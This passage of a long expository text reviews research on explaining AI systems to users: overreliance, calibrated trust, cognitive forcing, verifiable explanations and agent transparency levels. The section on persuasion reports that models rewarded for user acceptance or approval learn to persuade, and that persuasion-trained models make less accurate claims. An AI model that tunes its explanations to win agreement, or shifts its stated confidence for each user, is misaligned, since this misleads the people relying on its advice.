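A second group also starts at 12, but its page contains an empty explanation: "The program examines each email carefully and considers all the relevant details before deciding how urgent it is." This could describe almost any program that sorts emails, yet the second group reaches 15. The extra three can't come from information about the program, because the page contained none. They may come from practice, or from trying harder after reading something that sounded helpful. The part that the real page's content accounts for is

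(16 − 12) − (15 − 12) = 1 item.

Even that one-item difference could be due to chance. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 3 items, the standard error of the difference between the mean scores of two groups of *n* people is 3 × √(2 ÷ *n*). With 25 people in each group, this is about 0.85, so chance could easily produce a difference of 1 item. With 150 in each group, it is about 0.35, and chance would rarely produce a difference that large.

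Hong and Roth's participants answered each question twice, and no group received an empty explanation. Even their gain of two percentage points may therefore be partly due to having a second try.

The choice of emails matters too. Suppose the program sorted 15 of the 20 test emails correctly. An employee who can recognise an urgent email could ignore the page, assume that the program is always right and score 15 out of 20. To show that she understands the program, she has to predict its mistakes. For example, she has to know that it marks a newsletter urgent because a sale ends on Friday, and leaves "nobody in our office can log in" for later because the message has no date.

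The company should report the score on the program's mistakes separately. A total of 16 out of 20 could mean that employees predicted all 15 correct labels and one of the five mistakes, or 11 correct labels and all five mistakes. They know where the program goes wrong only in the second case. If the company chooses test emails so that the program mislabels half of them, anyone who assumes the program is always right will score 10, the same as someone guessing. The company should then tell employees that it chose the emails deliberately, or they will think the program is wrong half the time.

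### Seeing the formula and missing the error

The best-known experiments on this problem found that people could predict a model well and still be worse at correcting its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, had 3,800 people estimate the prices of New York apartments over four experiments. Most had help from a model that calculated each price with a simple formula. In the first experiment, about 1,000 people saw one of four versions of the model:

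- two inputs, bathrooms and floor area, with the formula visible;
- the same two inputs, with the formula hidden;
- eight inputs, with the formula visible;
- the same eight inputs, with the formula hidden.

About 250 other participants had no model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two formulas gave the same rounded price for almost every apartment. Any difference between the groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

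After ten practice apartments, participants saw 12 new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction and then estimated the price themselves. The last two were unusual one-bedroom apartments, one with two bathrooms and the other with three. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its predictions for both were far too high.

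People who saw the two-input formula were the best at predicting the model's prices, but they did not follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, even though doing so would have made their estimates more accurate. For the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see a formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who couldn't. This was true of visible formulas in general, so the number of inputs doesn't seem to have been the cause. For the two-bathroom apartment, people without any model made the most accurate estimates.

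The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices typical of the whole United States, and found similar results. In the third, people estimated every price before they knew there would be a model, and saw their own estimate again when they revised it. This time, seeing the formula made no difference to how well they corrected the errors.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the apartment itself. People might also have stuck to a high price because they had just predicted that the model would give one. For the fourth experiment, the researchers removed the prediction step, used only the two-input model and warned some of the 800 participants when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people again made smaller corrections if they saw the formula, so the prediction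 step can't have been the only cause. With the warning, the difference essentially disappeared, which supports the distraction explanation.

Too much detail may do harm in other ways. In the first two experiments, people who saw the eight-input formula were the worst at predicting the model's output, and their own price estimates were the least accurate. This comes from an unplanned analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main results.

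These experiments seriously weaken the idea that a readable model is enough of an explanation. But they tested laypeople with one kind of formula and one kind of decision, and an estate agent would probably notice a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. A visible formula also has uses the task didn't measure. The researchers, for example, could tell from the formula which apartments it would get wrong.

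In the later *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, people who could see how the algorithm worked generalised much better than people who got explanations of individual results. This fits the earlier finding that a visible formula helps prediction. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested how well people detect language models' errors. High school graduates received maths, physics and chemistry problems that were mostly too hard for them to solve, along with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. Each participant judged eight answers and earned money for correct judgments. The percentages for wrong answers below are calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

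| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| An argument that it is right | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |
| The model's reasoning text | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of that text | 65% | 52% |

An argument for the answer made people more willing to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. Palod and colleagues conclude that only arguments on both sides helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't fully support this, because people who saw the reasoning text judged just as many answers correctly (60.4%) as people who saw both sides. Each group had only 25 people, so a gap of a few points could also be due to chance. The experiment is another reason not to rely on ratings, since participants rated the reasoning text and its summary the least helpful for understanding how the model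 had reached its answer.

### How often researchers test on people

Researchers who propose new ways of explaining AI rarely seem to run tests like these. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, identified 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found that 128, or 0.7%, included tests of their methods on people.

The true share is almost certainly higher, because Suh and colleagues searched only the titles and abstracts of the 18,254 papers for phrases such as "user evaluation", "human experiment" and "user interview". That left 253 papers to check by hand. Sixteen were off topic, 128 had tested their methods on people and 109 had not. The search terms didn't include "user study" or "participants", so the search could miss papers that described their tests only in those words. For example, the abstract by Chromik and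 colleagues mentions 40 participants and 107 crowd workers but contains none of the search phrases.

Suh and colleagues argue that even if the real number were ten times higher, it would still be only 7%. They also cite Nauta and colleagues' review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five had tested with users. That figure is probably a better guide to how common testing is, at least at those conferences, but it still means that most papers had no user test.

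Some of the 128 tests were also weak. Many papers asked participants only whether they found a system explainable, or compared a new explanation with one that was obviously worse. Thirteen papers didn't report how many people took part. In *Explainability Fact Sheets*, Sokol and Flach (2020) proposed that every explanation method come with a standard document that describes, among other things, how its developers validated it. This would at least make a missing or poor test easy to notice.

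### Language models in place of users

Testing on people is slow and expensive, so some researchers use language models in place of users. Hong and Roth tested both. Explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for a weaker language model, about 15 for a stronger one, and 2 for people. Testing only on language models would have greatly overstated how much the explanations helped people.

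The comparison isn't exact. The language models judged explanations from three systems, while the people saw only a selection of GPT-4's. The language models also had to decide whether they had enough information to make a prediction, so some of their improvement may come from attempting more questions. However, Hong and Roth also compared individual predictions on the questions people had answered, and the language model agreed with the people only about 60% of the time, when random answers to yes/no questions would agree 50% of the time.

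A language model can take in every word of an explanation and apply it to the next question, whereas people skim, get distracted and bring their own ideas about how the system works. Simulated students were likewise more coherent than real ones. A more capable model isn't necessarily a better stand-in for a person. In Hong and Roth's study, the stronger model gained less from the explanations because it could already predict many of the answers without them.

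The problem also occurs outside language models. MIT Lincoln Laboratory reports that a disability researcher told Suh's team about developers who test tools for blind people on sighted people in blindfolds. Those testers lack a blind person's experience of getting things done without sight. Telling a language model to act like an accountant may fail in a similar way, because the model still has information about how language models use tools.

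A simulated user can still be a cheap first check. If a capable language model can't predict the email program's labels from the company's page, the page probably leaves out something important. If it can, the information is there, but the company still doesn't know whether its employees will find and use it.

Builders also use language models to write the test questions, which can change the result. When language models freely rewrote the questions in Hong and Roth's study, explanations changed people's accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. When the researchers made specific kinds of changes, such as replacing "all" with "some" or adding a relevant fact, explanations raised accuracy by 2 to 6 points. These differences are uncertain because the study had only 100 predictions for each kind of question. A builder should still choose the kinds of changes to test before seeing any results, and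 should base them on the cases users will meet in their work.

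## Trust and when to rely on the system

An employee who can predict the email program's labels still has to decide which ones to accept. Being able to predict them isn't enough, since Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who could see a model's formula often corrected its errors less than people who couldn't. An explanation that only increases her trust in the program will lead her to accept more labels, including the wrong ones.

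Researchers usually aim for *calibrated trust*, which rises and falls with the system's reliability in the case at hand. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* traces the term to Lee and See, who used calibration to mean the accuracy of a person's trust. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behavior. A person who trusts a system too much may follow its advice when it is wrong (*overreliance*), and one who trusts it too little may reject advice that would have helped.

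### Three routes to trust

The National Academies committee uses Lee and See's 2004 model to describe how explanations affect trust. People tend to trust whatever makes them feel good, safe and rewarded, so an explanation can raise trust by sounding friendly or confident. People may also trust a system because it resembles a known pattern. A system that talks like a pilot can earn the trust people give to pilots, regardless of what it says. Finally, people can base their trust on analysis, by following the reasoning and judging whether it supports the conclusion. Analysis takes time, and the typical user may not be able to follow the system's reasoning.

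People can reasonably use feeling and resemblance to judge whether to trust each other. Learning to talk like a pilot takes years of training, so talking like one is fairly good evidence of being trained. This evidence loses most of its value with a language model, which can use the vocabulary of any profession even when it is wrong. Unlike feeling and resemblance, analysis depends on the information in the explanation about the case.

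### What an average can hide

Suppose the email program labels 80 out of 100 emails correctly, and the employee reviews every label. There are only two labels, so rejecting a wrong one gives her the right one. Without explanations, she accepts 70 of the 80 right labels and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. With explanations, she accepts 78 of the right labels and 17 of the wrong ones. The company then uses the program in another department, where emails rarely mention dates and it gets 60 out of 100 right. She still accepts the same proportions of right and wrong labels.

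| Program's accuracy | Explanations | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | no | 70 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 80 |
| 80% | yes | 78 of 80 | 3 of 20 | 81 |
| 60% | no | 52.5 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 72.5 |
| 60% | yes | 58.5 of 60 | 6 of 40 | 64.5 |

In the first department, the explanations seem to help slightly, because she gets 8 more decisions right where the program was right and 7 fewer where it was wrong. They have mostly made her agree with the program more often. She now accepts 95 labels out of 100, and she would still get 80 right if she accepted all of them.

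If *a* is the program's accuracy, the explanations add 0.10*a* to her share of correct decisions, because she accepts 97.5% of right labels instead of 87.5%. They subtract 0.35(1 − *a*), because she rejects 15% of wrong labels instead of 50%. The explanations therefore raise her score if *a* is above about 0.78 and lower it if *a* is below that, although she is equally bad at spotting errors either way. Users' average accuracy thus partly depends on how accurate the researchers made the AI, so a study has to report the rates for right and wrong advice separately.

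Counting how often people follow wrong advice also has a weakness, because it can count a sensible decision as a mistake. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, it is sensible to follow the AI, even in the rare case where the AI turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld would judge reliance by whether the person followed whichever of the two was more likely to be right, given what the person could know. Experienced photographers do this when they use a camera's automatic exposure but override it in snow, where they know it tends to fail. This standard is close to calibrated trust, but it is harder to measure, so most experiments still count accepted errors.

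### Explanations that make people agree

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that earlier studies had usually paired people with a much more accurate AI, so anything that made people agree with the AI raised their scores. For their own experiment, they chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. Some people judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, with help from an AI that was right 84% of the time. Others answered logic questions of the kind used for law school admissions, where the AI was right 65% of the time. The researchers recruited 1,626 people, and after screening, about 100 completed each version of each task.

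Everyone who had help saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words or phrases for reviews and a short argument for logic questions. People judging beer reviews were right 89% of the time when they saw only the answer and the confidence, and 88% of the time when the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer. Accuracy seemed unchanged overall because the explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. This happened with both beer reviews and logic questions.

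One exception was book reviews, where explanations improved people's accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, and participants learned after each answer whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people saw the AI fail on obvious cases and stopped listening to it. In a sample of comments, 30% of people given book reviews described mostly ignoring the AI, compared with 11% of people given logic questions. If the researchers are right, people did better because they had seen the AI make errors, not because of the explanations.

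*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found the same pattern when it tested plain-language explanations for advice from an AI that combines several kinds of data. Explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The combined score for appropriate reliance went up, but the researchers warn that this doesn't show that people were telling good advice from bad.

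### Longer answers and misplaced confidence

A longer explanation can raise trust even if its argument is no better. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people a language model's answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions, with an explanation of each. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers also recorded the probability that the model assigned to the answer. This probability is part of the model's internal state, and chat programs normally don't display it.

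The models' probabilities and the participants' estimates can be compared by how often each gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would do this 50% of the time. The models' probabilities did it about 75% to 78% of the time, and the participants' estimates only 59% to 60%. So the models had useful information about when they were likely to be wrong, but their explanations conveyed very little of it.

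In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest version, about nine words long, gave only the answer and the model's confidence. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They were more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none.

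The same experiment varied whether the text began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and people adjusted their estimates accordingly. The researchers then kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's own probability, and in this subset people's confidence was much closer to the models' real accuracy. This only simulates a system that always matches its wording to its confidence, since no participant used one, but it supports adding a short statement of the model's actual confidence to any explanation. The models in the study are long out of date, and newer ones may express doubt better. The effect of length depends on readers, who have probably changed less.

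Matching the wording did not help participants choose better answers themselves, since they mostly lacked the knowledge to do so. When they chose a different answer from the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Fok and Weld make the same point with two invented people, Avery and Blake, who can always tell whether an AI is right. The AI is right only 10% of the time. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%, and with the AI they reach 82% and 55%. Both rely on the AI perfectly, but knowing that an answer is wrong reveals the right one only when there are two options.

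Most people in Steyvers and colleagues' study had no relevant expertise, but even expertise doesn't fully protect people from relying on a model when it is wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) analyses 736 answers that physicians gave first alone and then with a language model's help. When a physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician switched to the model's answer 64.3% of the time. Physicians kept their own answer 64.6% of the time when they were right and the model was wrong.

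When physicians judged that at least one of the model's cited sources supported its answer, they adopted right advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% otherwise, but they resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, compared with 92% otherwise. The researchers did not assign the supporting sources at random. Physicians who already found an answer convincing may have read its sources more generously, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. Even so, the results suggest that adding references is not enough to keep experts alert.

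The experiment by Palod and colleagues, in which half of the answers were wrong, also suggests that explanations people like can mislead them. When participants found the model's reasoning text helpful, they judged 87% of the answers to be right, and 56% of their judgements were correct. When they found the text unhelpful, they accepted only 36% of the answers, and 67% of their judgements were correct. Participants chose these ratings themselves, so the two sets of answers differ in other ways. But a builder who keeps the explanations users rate as helpful could easily end up selecting the ones that make errors hardest to notice.

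### Making people think first

Much overreliance seems to happen before people have weighed any explanation. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted plausible false statements in a language model's replies and checked how many ended up in people's finished work. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises the results for the 77 participants, who answered a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip. Those who relied on the model least read the task carefully first. Those who relied on it most tended to skip that careful reading and copy whole paragraphs, and they sometimes hesitated over a false statement before accepting it.

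These habits may just reflect how careful a person is, so researchers have to make people think first to find out whether it makes a difference. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, with figures for flavour and carbohydrates. In a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, so its advice was wrong.

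Some participants saw the advice and explanation immediately. The others had to decide before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it. These three designs were meant to interrupt a quick judgement, which the researchers call *cognitive forcing*. The designs did about equally well, so the researchers grouped them together in the analysis, which covered 199 people.

| Choosing which ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
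|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing clearly reduced overreliance, but people with no AI still did far better on the meals where the AI was wrong. The overall score also barely changed, and people seem to have lost part of what they gained from resisting bad advice because they resisted good advice too. If the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, then on the meals where it was right, people must have been correct roughly 72% of the time when they saw the advice immediately and roughly 67% of the time with cognitive forcing.

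When the AI was wrong, people also tended to do worst with the designs they preferred and trusted most. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, only people who enjoy effortful thinking improved significantly when the AI was wrong. On the easier part in the table, they and the people who don't enjoy it improved by similar amounts. Adding a 30-second delay to every email label will mostly lead to complaints. The delay makes more sense for decisions that are rare and have serious consequences if wrong, such as refusing a loan.

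### Making the answer easy to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, start from the idea that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they would gain from it. Most explanations don't make checking easier, so people have no reason to check more often. They tested this with mazes because they could control how much effort the task took. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI named the right one 80% of the time. Some participants saw only its answer, and others also saw its path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

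The first study had 340 participants. In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance. In the largest mazes, with 50 squares on each side, it reduced overreliance and, in an unplanned analysis, improved accuracy. In a maze that large, following a highlighted path is much less work than searching for the exit.

In the next study, the same path appeared as a list of directions ("left, up, right"). People overrelied more with the list than with the highlighted path, and about as much as with no explanation. When the researchers turned the path blue after it crossed a wall, nobody followed the AI's wrong answers, though only 15 people saw this version. Paying 50 cents per correct maze instead of one cent also reduced overreliance. These results fit the theory well, but mazes are unusual because a wrong path always has a visible fault, while the explanation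 for a wrong diagnosis may have none.

Fok and Weld argue more generally that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. A path drawn through a maze does this, and so does a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia that gives Einstein's birthplace. Highlighted words in a film review don't, because a review can praise the special effects and still conclude that the film is terrible.

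Fok and Weld support the claim with a table of 29 tasks from published experiments. They classified the explanations as making verification possible in five of these, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, explanations never clearly produced that result. This division may be too clean, because Fok and Weld already knew the results when they classified the explanations. One of the five successes also appears to be a quiz study that Bansal and colleagues had earlier listed among cases where the AI would have done better alone.

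The meal experiment, which is not in their table, complicates the claim. The AI listed the ingredients it had recognised, and participants could see the photograph, so they could have noticed when an important ingredient was missing from the list. Few did when the advice appeared immediately. Cognitive forcing helped, but most people still chose the wrong ingredient. So a check has to be easy as well as possible, and the person needs a reason to do it.

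*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) gives more direct support, from experiments with a chatbot that answers questions about data. Each claim had a citation that opened a small window with the steps and results behind it. Compared with no explanation, the citations made people rate correct claims as more accurate and incorrect claims as less accurate, as calibrated trust requires. Showing the program code was less effective at exposing wrong claims, presumably because code is harder to read. The experiments measured ratings rather than decisions. Still, these citations showed the steps behind each claim, whereas a citation to a medical paper, as in the physicians' case, can be relevant to an answer without showing that the answer is right for the patient.

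The email program's explanations help the employee check its urgent labels, but not its decisions to leave emails for later. If the program marks a newsletter urgent, it can show the sentence that triggered the label, "our sale ends on Friday", and she can reject the label in a second. If it leaves "nobody in our office can log in" for later because it found no date, it has no sentence to show. She would have to read the email to check, so the program would save her no time. Fok and Weld describe the same limit in mazes. If the AI's route goes through a wall, a person can see that the route is wrong, but not that the maze has no way out.

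Fok and Weld also argue, contrary to much of the work on internal states, that it hardly matters whether an explanation of a single decision is faithful. If a model guesses an answer and then produces a valid proof of it, the proof is useful even though the model didn't use it to reach the answer. This argument holds for answers that people can verify completely, but not for the loan applicant, who needs to know what the lender's model actually did so that she can contest the decision, or for anyone who wants to foresee the next error. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people learn a system's abilities over time. The photographer who overrides the camera in snow relies on that kind of knowledge.

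Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, want users to probe a system instead of reading fluent reasons from it. They imagine a clinic that decides which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. A rule gives 1 point for an abnormal heart tracing, 1 for a raised level of the protein troponin and 0.5 for being over 65, and subtracts 1 if the pain has a clear cause outside the heart. A patient needs 2 points to be seen that day. One patient has 1.5 points until a raised troponin result brings the total to 2.5, so a nurse can tell the physician exactly what changed the decision. A chatbot given the same facts answers "it depends on the overall picture" when the physician asks what would reverse its advice.

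The chatbot's lines are invented, and a current model connected to the clinic's rule could run it again with a different value. The example still shows what to ask of a system that gives advice. But probing a system only reveals what it would do, which may not be what it should do. The nurse can confirm that troponin tipped the score, but to judge whether 2 points is a sensible threshold, she still needs evidence about how patients above and below it have fared.

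### Evidence instead of a recommendation

A system could also avoid overreliance by giving people evidence instead of recommendations. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, compares two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and then justifies it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you raise. Miller proposes that decision tools behave like Prudence, and calls this approach *evaluative AI*.

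The argument rests on research into how experts decide. Experts tend to think of a few likely options by intuition and then look for evidence on each, and good experts look for evidence against each option as well as for it. A recommendation disrupts this process by fixing attention on one option. In Miller's view, ordinary explanations make this worse because they give reasons for the recommended option and against the others. A loan officer using an evaluative tool would choose which options to examine, without being shown a recommendation such as "refuse". She could select "approve €20,000" and learn that the applicant's income is steady but that the payments would take 40% of it, then select "approve €12,500" and compare.

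Miller limits the proposal to fairly important and infrequent decisions where a person is accountable and has time, which excludes tasks like sorting emails. Miller also reports that only three people in an audience of more than 100 preferred Bluster to the other friend. This is weak evidence about what people would use, because participants in the meal experiment tended to dislike the designs that made them think.

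Experiments have had mixed results on whether showing people evidence for and against a hypothesis improves their decisions. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) built a tool that gives this evidence for whichever hypothesis the user considers. People made more accurate decisions with it than with a recommendation or with an explanation alone, and relied on the AI less. They also rejected slightly more good advice than people who got a recommendation. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no improvement in decisions, and its participants engaged only superficially with the evidence.

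Studies that keep the AI's recommendation but add opposing arguments are also inconclusive. Bansal and colleagues also explained the AI's second choice when its confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve. Palod and colleagues found no clear advantage in showing people arguments for and against an answer instead of the model's reasoning text.

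So the proposal looks promising for people who will read the evidence but does little for others. This is partly because readers need to be able to check the arguments. Two opposing arguments show a reader that there is something to decide, but if she can't check either, she may just pick the better-written one. An evaluative tool can also make a recommendation implicitly. If it lists four points for refusing the loan and one vague point for approving it, the officer will read that as a recommendation to refuse. Someone has to check that the evidence on each side is as strong as the data allow.

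### When explaining turns into persuading

Both a good explanation and a good sales pitch involve estimating what a user believes, choosing facts to change those beliefs and wording them for that person. Even model reconciliation, which rules out corrections that the robot's own model contradicts, allows an explanation to include only the true facts that favour the robot's plan.

Some evidence suggests that knowing personal details about a listener helps a language model persuade them. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people briefly debate either another person or GPT-4 online. Some opponents received details about the participant, such as age, gender, education and political affiliation. The odds of moving people closer to the opponent's side were about 81% higher for GPT-4 with these details than for a human opponent. Without the details,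 GPT-4's lead was smaller and could have been due to chance. The debates covered social and political questions with assigned sides, so the result is about opinions and doesn't show whether people would accept advice they could later find to be wrong.

Later and much larger experiments suggest that personal details matter less. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), almost 77,000 people talked with 19 language models about political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to persuade made it up to 27% more persuasive, while personalisation added little. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

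Some of the concern about explanations therefore lies with how the system is trained rather than with its user model. A developer who rewards a system whenever users accept its advice is training it to persuade, even if the developer calls the output an explanation. Palod and colleagues suspect that something like this already happens, because developers train language models on people's approval, and people approve of answers that satisfy them. A better reward would credit the system both when users accept right advice and when they reject wrong advice.

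Telling users to be careful is the easiest safeguard and probably the weakest. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* cites a 2026 randomised trial that, according to its title, found that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings fail. Steyvers and colleagues' results favour having the system express doubt about a specific answer over giving a general warning. Pafla and colleagues would go further and call a system explainable only if its users can probe and correct it.

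Builders can also limit what the user model changes in an explanation. It can affect the wording and whether an accountant is told what a tool call is, but it should not affect how confident the system sounds or whether the explanation includes the evidence against the system's advice. A builder can test this by running the explainer on one case with several invented users and comparing the claims in each version. If an accountant reads that an answer is "almost certainly" right and an engineer reads "probably", the builder has to correct the explainer before release, because neither user will see the other's version.

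## Explaining during shared work

A developer asks a coding agent to move an online shop to a new payment provider. The job takes six hours, during which she works on the shop's search page. If she stops at noon to read why the agent rewrote the refund code at eleven, it will have changed several more files by the time she finishes. She may also have edited one of those files herself.

During shared work, the AI system's internal state keeps changing, the person has other things to attend to, and each side's next step depends on what the other has done. The person therefore can't study an explanation for as long as she likes, as a loan applicant can once her application has been refused. She needs *situation awareness*, which means perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means and foreseeing what comes next.

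*The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) simulated work with several autonomous agents and found that supervising more of them raised people's workload and lowered their situation awareness. Transparency helped, but reading about what a system is doing also takes effort. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), people who supervised drones reported more workload as the number of autonomous actions and accompanying explanations increased. Since both increased together, the study can't show how much of the extra workload came from the explanations.

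### Three levels of transparency

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), from the US Army Research Laboratory, is a common guide to what a system should show. It defines three levels of information, modelled on the three parts of situation awareness. The payment job could provide an example of each level.

| Level | What the system shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
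| 1 | its current state, goals and proposed actions | "Rewriting the refund code. Next step: delete the old payment records." |
| 2 | its reasons, and the constraints it took into account | "The new provider can't read records in the old format." |
| 3 | the results it predicts, with their likelihood and uncertainty | "Refunds on last year's orders may fail. Only this year's have been tested." |

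According to the psychological theory behind the model, people have to perceive and understand a situation before they can foresee what comes next. The levels of transparency don't have to build on each other this way. Chen and colleagues point out that an operator with little time may need only the proposed action and its likely result. Once the developer knows that refunds may fail, she can stop the agent from deleting the records, even if she has heard nothing about formats.

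Explanations during shared work aim to produce calibrated trust. Besides accepted and rejected suggestions, Chen and colleagues count cases in which an operator notices that a plan is bad but replaces it with another bad plan.

### Experiments with unmanned vehicles

The best-known test of the levels is an experiment by Mercado and colleagues, *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016). Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles, and for every mission an agent recommended one plan and a backup. Each person completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of the eight, the agent was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions or intelligence reports. The National Academies committee quotes the gains:

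| Information added | Right recommendations used | Wrong recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons (levels 1 and 2, compared with level 1) | +11% | +12% |
| Uncertainty (all three levels, compared with 1 and 2) | +2% | +14% |

Trust and perceived usability also rose, while workload and response time did not. The information about uncertainty mostly helped people reject bad plans, which is close to what calibrated trust requires. But the conditions were favourable, because the agent failed on three missions out of eight, which gave people a strong reason to check it. Everyone also saw at least level 1, so the experiment doesn't show what that level contributes by itself.

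*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, describes a similar study that replicated the improvement. Later experiments in Australia also found a benefit, but mostly a less useful one. In one of them, reported in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose between two vehicles for each of 200 missions, with advice from a program that was right 75% of the time. The basic display showed how much weight the program gave to travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery. A fuller display also showed how it had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had considered. With the fuller display, people used the advice more accurately, decided faster and reported less workload.

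The group repeated the comparison in two further experiments, and neither showed a clear overall gain in accuracy. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) then pooled all six of the group's experiments on this task. The fuller display improved accuracy on average, but only because people accepted correct advice more often. They didn't clearly get better at rejecting wrong advice, and they became more inclined to agree with the program in general.

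This is surprising, because in the two 2025 experiments the fuller display exposed the program's mistakes. If the program had overlooked the rain, the rain symbol was on the map but missing from the program's chart. But to find the mistake, people had to compare the chart with the map symbol by symbol. In Mercado's task, people may have found it easier to notice that a plan ignored the commander's wishes.

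Two obvious remedies also failed. In the 2024 experiment, some participants saw each recommendation labeled "somewhat" or "highly" confident. They rejected more advice when the label was "somewhat", but they rejected right advice as well as wrong and gained nothing overall. In 2025, participants could choose the display for each mission. They chose the fuller one 41% of the time. They chose it more often when a mission seemed difficult, but not when a mistake would cost them a larger part of their bonus. Their accuracy was no better than with a fixed display. In the second experiment, 21 of the 88 participants never chose the fuller display, so a builder shouldn't put an important warning behind a button.

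Results from other settings are mixed. Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. Van de Merwe's dissertation on avoiding ship collisions, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, found that transparency affected situation awareness and performance but not workload. In *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022), passengers in simulated self-driving cars understood the situation better with an explanation, but its level made no significant difference. The rides lasted only 30 to 45 seconds and the passengers had nothing else to do, so they could watch the road the whole time.

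The value of a fuller explanation may depend on how uncertain the task is. In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, people diagnosed spacecraft faults with an AI system. They did worse when the evidence was ambiguous, and more advanced explanations helped most in those cases. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task* (Boyer, Robinson and colleagues, *Human Factors*, published online June 2026) measures how the type of explanation affects performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and preference in a changing simulation. Measuring all five in one task makes sense because the Australian experiments show that trust can rise without people catching more errors.

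### When to explain

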